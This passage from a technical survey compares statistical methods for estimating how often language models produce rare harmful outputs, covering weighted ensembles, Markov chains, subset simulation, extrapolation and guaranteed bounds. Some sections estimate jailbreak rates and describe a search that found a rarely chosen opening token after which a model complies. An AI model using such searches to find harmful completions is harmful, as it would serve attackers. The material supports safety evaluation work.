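| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 10.5% | 12.5% | 44.7% | 732 | 0.47 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 72.8% | 91.2% | 0.1% | 4,085 | 0.18 |
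| Weighted Ensemble, toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 49.7% | 5.9% | 97.3% | 751 | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, hybrid | 1.29 | 2.00 | 4.2% | 2.9% | 76.7% | 752 | 2.16 |

The hybrid is the only method in the table that beats naive Monte Carlo, needing about half as many samples. A single run still has a standard deviation of 1.6 times μ. Liu and colleagues emphasise the error of the mean, but even for the hybrid, the mean of 40 runs has a standard error of about 25%, and the reference value is based on only 13 hits. Differences such as 4% against 10% are therefore within the noise.

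With a poor progress score, Weighted Ensemble does worse than plain sampling. If a bin holds 90% of the probability but gets 10% of the walkers, it contributes nine times as much variance while the texts are being extended as it would under plain sampling. This allocation is worthwhile only if the event rarely starts from that bin. The other columns do not show the problem, since the toxicity score alone gives the highest hit rate and random bins give the highest ESS. That ESS must include samples outside the event, because there are only about 14 hits per run.

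On Llama-3.1-8B and three categories of harmful request, the hybrid's average estimates over five runs were off by 14%, 16% and 26%. Those from twisted sequential Monte Carlo were 54%, 79% and 100% too low, the last because it returned zero in every run. These events are not very rare, however, with reference probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. With the same 1,024 samples, naive Monte Carlo would have had a standard deviation of 0.50 percentage points on the first category and 0.60 on the second, compared with 0.52 and 0.76 for Weighted Ensemble. Weighted Ensemble was clearly more precise only on the rarest category, where its standard deviation was 0.07 percentage points, compared with 0.16 for naive Monte Carlo.

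### When the definition of the event changes

Safety teams often revise what counts as harmful after an evaluation, for example by adding a set of outputs C to the event A. The ideal proposal for A gives C zero probability, so its samples include no outputs from C and the support condition fails for the enlarged event. Weighted Ensemble samples from the target, so the same walkers and shares give an unbiased estimate of any event's probability.

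Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold on another story prompt, without drawing new samples. The table gives all probabilities in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Threshold | Reference | Steered-model method | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Weighted Ensemble, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | 4.39 | 4.53 | 4.72 | 4.23 |
| 4.5 | 6.58 | 5.25 | 5.53 | 6.77 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 7.79 | 7.65 | 12.1 |
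| 3 | 28.9 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 28.5 |

The real proposals still give the added outputs some probability, so their estimates remain unbiased in principle. But they sample those outputs too rarely, and the estimates come out about 60% too low at the lowest threshold. The test suits Weighted Ensemble because the progress score for the old event also ranks texts for the new one. For an unrelated kind of harm, the old bins would be close to random, and the Weighted Ensemble estimate would be unbiased but very noisy. An analyst using importance sampling can instead train a second proposal for the added outputs and mix it with the first.

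### Markov chains over whole outputs

Wu and Hilton tilted the distribution of inputs by a logit. The same tilt works for outputs if the analyst has a score s(x) for the complete text:

q_θ(x) = p(x) · e^(θs(x))/Z(θ)

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues sample from it with a Markov chain. Each step cuts the current text at a random position, lets the target rewrite the rest, and accepts the new text with probability

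min(1, e^(θ[s(new) − s(old)]))

The target's probabilities cancel because the target itself writes the new ending, so the chain needs only the ability to continue a text.

To recover the probabilities under the target, they ran chains at several values of θ and treated all the samples as one mixture. If a proportion αⱼ of the samples comes from the tilt θⱼ, the weight of a text is

w(x) = 1/Σⱼ [αⱼ · e^(θⱼ s(x))/Z(θⱼ)]

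The unknown constants Z(θⱼ) are averages under the target, so the analyst can also estimate them from the mixture, solving for all of them together. Ordinary samples from the target made up about 3% of the mixture, which caps the weights at about 35, as in Hesterberg's defensive mixtures.

The test model, TinyStories-8M, writes simple children's stories. One rare event was a story that scored as very hard to read on a standard readability index based on word and sentence length. With about 400 million generated tokens per method, plain sampling reached only index values that also occur in the training stories. The chains reached values far beyond these, where the probability density is orders of magnitude lower. Many of the extreme stories were one syllable repeated dozens of times, yet the model gave them a high probability.

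This method's weak point is slow mixing. If only one ordinary story in a million scores as high as the chain's current one, a strongly tilted chain accepts a complete rewrite about once in a million attempts, so the story's opening words hardly ever change. Dorman and colleagues capped the readability index at 15 partly because a few extreme stories had stopped the chains from moving. They also raised θ gradually and discarded every tilt at which parallel chains disagreed too much. Even so, doubling the length of the chains changed some tail estimates by nearly 100%. They think the tail values probably have the right order of magnitude.

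Like Iterative Unalignment, the method needs a smooth stand-in score for a yes-or-no event, and it has the same weakness if the score ignores one form of the event.

### Climbing through levels

*Subset simulation*, which Au and Beck introduced for structural engineering in 2001, and the closely related *multilevel splitting* break a rare event into a series of common ones. With a score s and thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, where a score of at least L_K is the event itself,

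μ = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1))

In subset simulation, the analyst draws N samples, sets the next threshold so that a tenth of them pass, and runs Markov chains from those to produce N new samples above the threshold. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ then takes nine levels. If the samples at each level were independent, the squared relative error would be 9 × 9/N, so 1,000 samples per level would give a relative error of 28%. Naive Monte Carlo would need more than 10¹⁰ samples to match that. In practice the samples are correlated, because the chains start from the few samples that passed and may not move far.

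*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies subset simulation to random inputs. It uses the token embeddings of a small open model to map 200 normally distributed numbers to a 40-token prompt. The Markov chain can then move through a continuous space while the tested model receives text. The method requires only the tested model's answers. One event was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000, and the estimated probability after 3,700 queries was 3.35 × 10⁻⁴.

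In four settings where plain sampling was feasible, the average of five runs fell within plain sampling's 95% confidence interval. Eshra and colleagues do not claim accuracy for much smaller probabilities. They also note that ties in the score, such as many answers of equal length, can bias the estimate. The choice of open model matters more. It changed some results by up to two orders of magnitude, because each model defines a different distribution of prompts, mostly unlike anything a user would type, and therefore a different μ.

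Parulekar and Liu searched the model's final-layer activations instead of text, where a Markov chain can follow gradients. Their score is the logit of the wanted token minus the highest other logit. This avoids the many zero estimates of Wu and Hilton's importance sampling. However, the chain needs a formula for the distribution of activations, so they fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to samples and estimated the event's probability under that fit. They traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. The chain may also reach activations that no input text produces.

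For jailbreaks there is no obvious score at all. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, computed one from the hidden states of a safety classifier, by comparing labelled failures with normal conversations. The region above a cut-off on this score does not match the true event, so they correct for the difference:

μ = P(score above the cut-off) · precision/recall

Here precision and recall are proportions that the analyst measures on labelled cases. With the best score, the average error was 2.6% when at least one user in 1,000 was adversarial, though the reference probabilities were uncertain by about 28%. The type of score that worked best on images of handwritten digits did poorly on jailbreaks. The correction is most vulnerable to errors in recall. If the labelled failures suggest a recall of 0.9 but unfamiliar jailbreaks reduce it to 0.3, the estimate is three times too low.

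Twisted sequential Monte Carlo uses positions in the text as its levels. At each position, *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) targets the distribution that the text so far would have if the complete text came from the desired distribution. For a rare event, this requires g, so the method uses a learned approximation of it. The approximation can fail badly, as in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, where five estimates were zero. Four of these five researchers had earlier combined twisted sequential Monte Carlo with adaptive levels.

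### Extrapolation

Quadratic logit decomposition beat importance sampling on raw estimates. It splits each sampled activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines each of these parts with every remainder. This turns n activations into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 samples become about 4.3 billion. The estimate is the proportion of these that produce the token.

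The method treats the two parts as independent, although transforming the activations beforehand only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose that every input that strongly favours the wanted token also favours a rival. Combining the first part of such an input with the remainder of an unrelated one removes the rival and creates a hit that no real input would cause. Parulekar and Liu attribute the method's overestimates to this assumption and find them largest for the rarest tokens.

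Whether this is a serious fault depends on how errors are penalised. With Parulekar and Liu's nearly symmetric loss, their splitting method beat the decomposition on the one- and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. With a loss that penalises underestimates much more, the decomposition did better.

An analyst who has a less safe copy of the target can extrapolate between the two models instead. The analyst mixes their logits at every token,

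mixed logits = a · (target's logits) + (1 − a) · (copy's logits)

measures how often the mixture misbehaves at values of a where this is common, and extends the trend to a = 1. This avoids importance weights entirely, so long outputs cause no collapse. But the estimate is no longer unbiased, and it depends on the shape of the trend. Suppose the rate is 10⁻¹, 10⁻¹·⁵ and 10⁻² at a = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. A straight line through the logarithms gives 10⁻³·⁵ for the target. If the next three steps lower the exponent by 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 instead of 0.5 each, the true rate is 10⁻⁴·¹, four times smaller.

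The problem is more serious when the two models fail in different ways. Suppose the target gives one kind of harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁶ and another with probability 9 × 10⁻⁶, and the copy gives only the first kind, but often. Then only the first kind shows up in the mixtures that misbehave often enough to measure. The line can fit perfectly and still give an estimate of 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the true total. Using the copy as a proposal would also miss the second kind in most runs.

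### Bounds that always hold

Every method so far can give an estimate that is far too low without any warning. A search can instead give a guaranteed lower bound on μ. The possible outputs of a language model form a tree in which each branch is a token with a known probability. If later text can't undo harm, then any harmful beginning contributes its full probability to μ. The total probability of the harmful beginnings found so far, without double counting, is therefore at most μ, however poor the search.

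Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use activations to direct such a search. They compare the activations of harmful and harmless answers, and expand the branch that best combines high probability with similarity to the harmful answers. One test on Phi-4 bounded the probability that an answer contains a term from a short list. With 1,000 generated tokens, the search gave a lower bound of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, while sampling with the same budget found no hits and gave only an upper limit of 26%. On a similar request to Llama-3.2-3B, the lower bound was 4 × 10⁻⁷ and the upper limit from sampling was 5%. The search also found an odd opening token that the model rarely chooses but after which it complies.

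These bounds are valid, but they leave μ uncertain by a factor of 10⁵ to 10¹³. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), which bounds the chance that a model reproduces a training text, points out that zero is also a valid lower bound. Its search works well when a few likely continuations hold most of the event's probability, which is plausible for memorised text. But a harmful answer can be worded in billions of ways, each with a tiny probability. The requirement that later text can't undo harm is also easier to meet with a word list than with a judge who reads the whole answer, since the answer may retract what it said earlier.

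Importance sampling and Weighted Ensemble give a looser bound of this kind without extra simulation. Their estimates are never negative and have a mean of at most μ, so by Markov's inequality an estimate exceeds 20μ in at most 5% of runs. One twentieth of the estimate is therefore a lower bound on μ with 95% confidence, even when the proposal misses part of the event.

A safety assessment mostly needs an upper bound. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) derives one by keeping part of the tree as a finite graph and sending the remaining probability to marked end points. Adding to the lower bound all the probability at those end points that could have led to the event gives an upper bound that is just as certain. Unless harm can be ruled out in the discarded texts, this bound is small only if the search has covered nearly all the probability. A search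 that keeps 99.9% of the probability at each of 100 tokens discards 9.5% of the total, so its upper bound stays above 9.5% however rare the event is.
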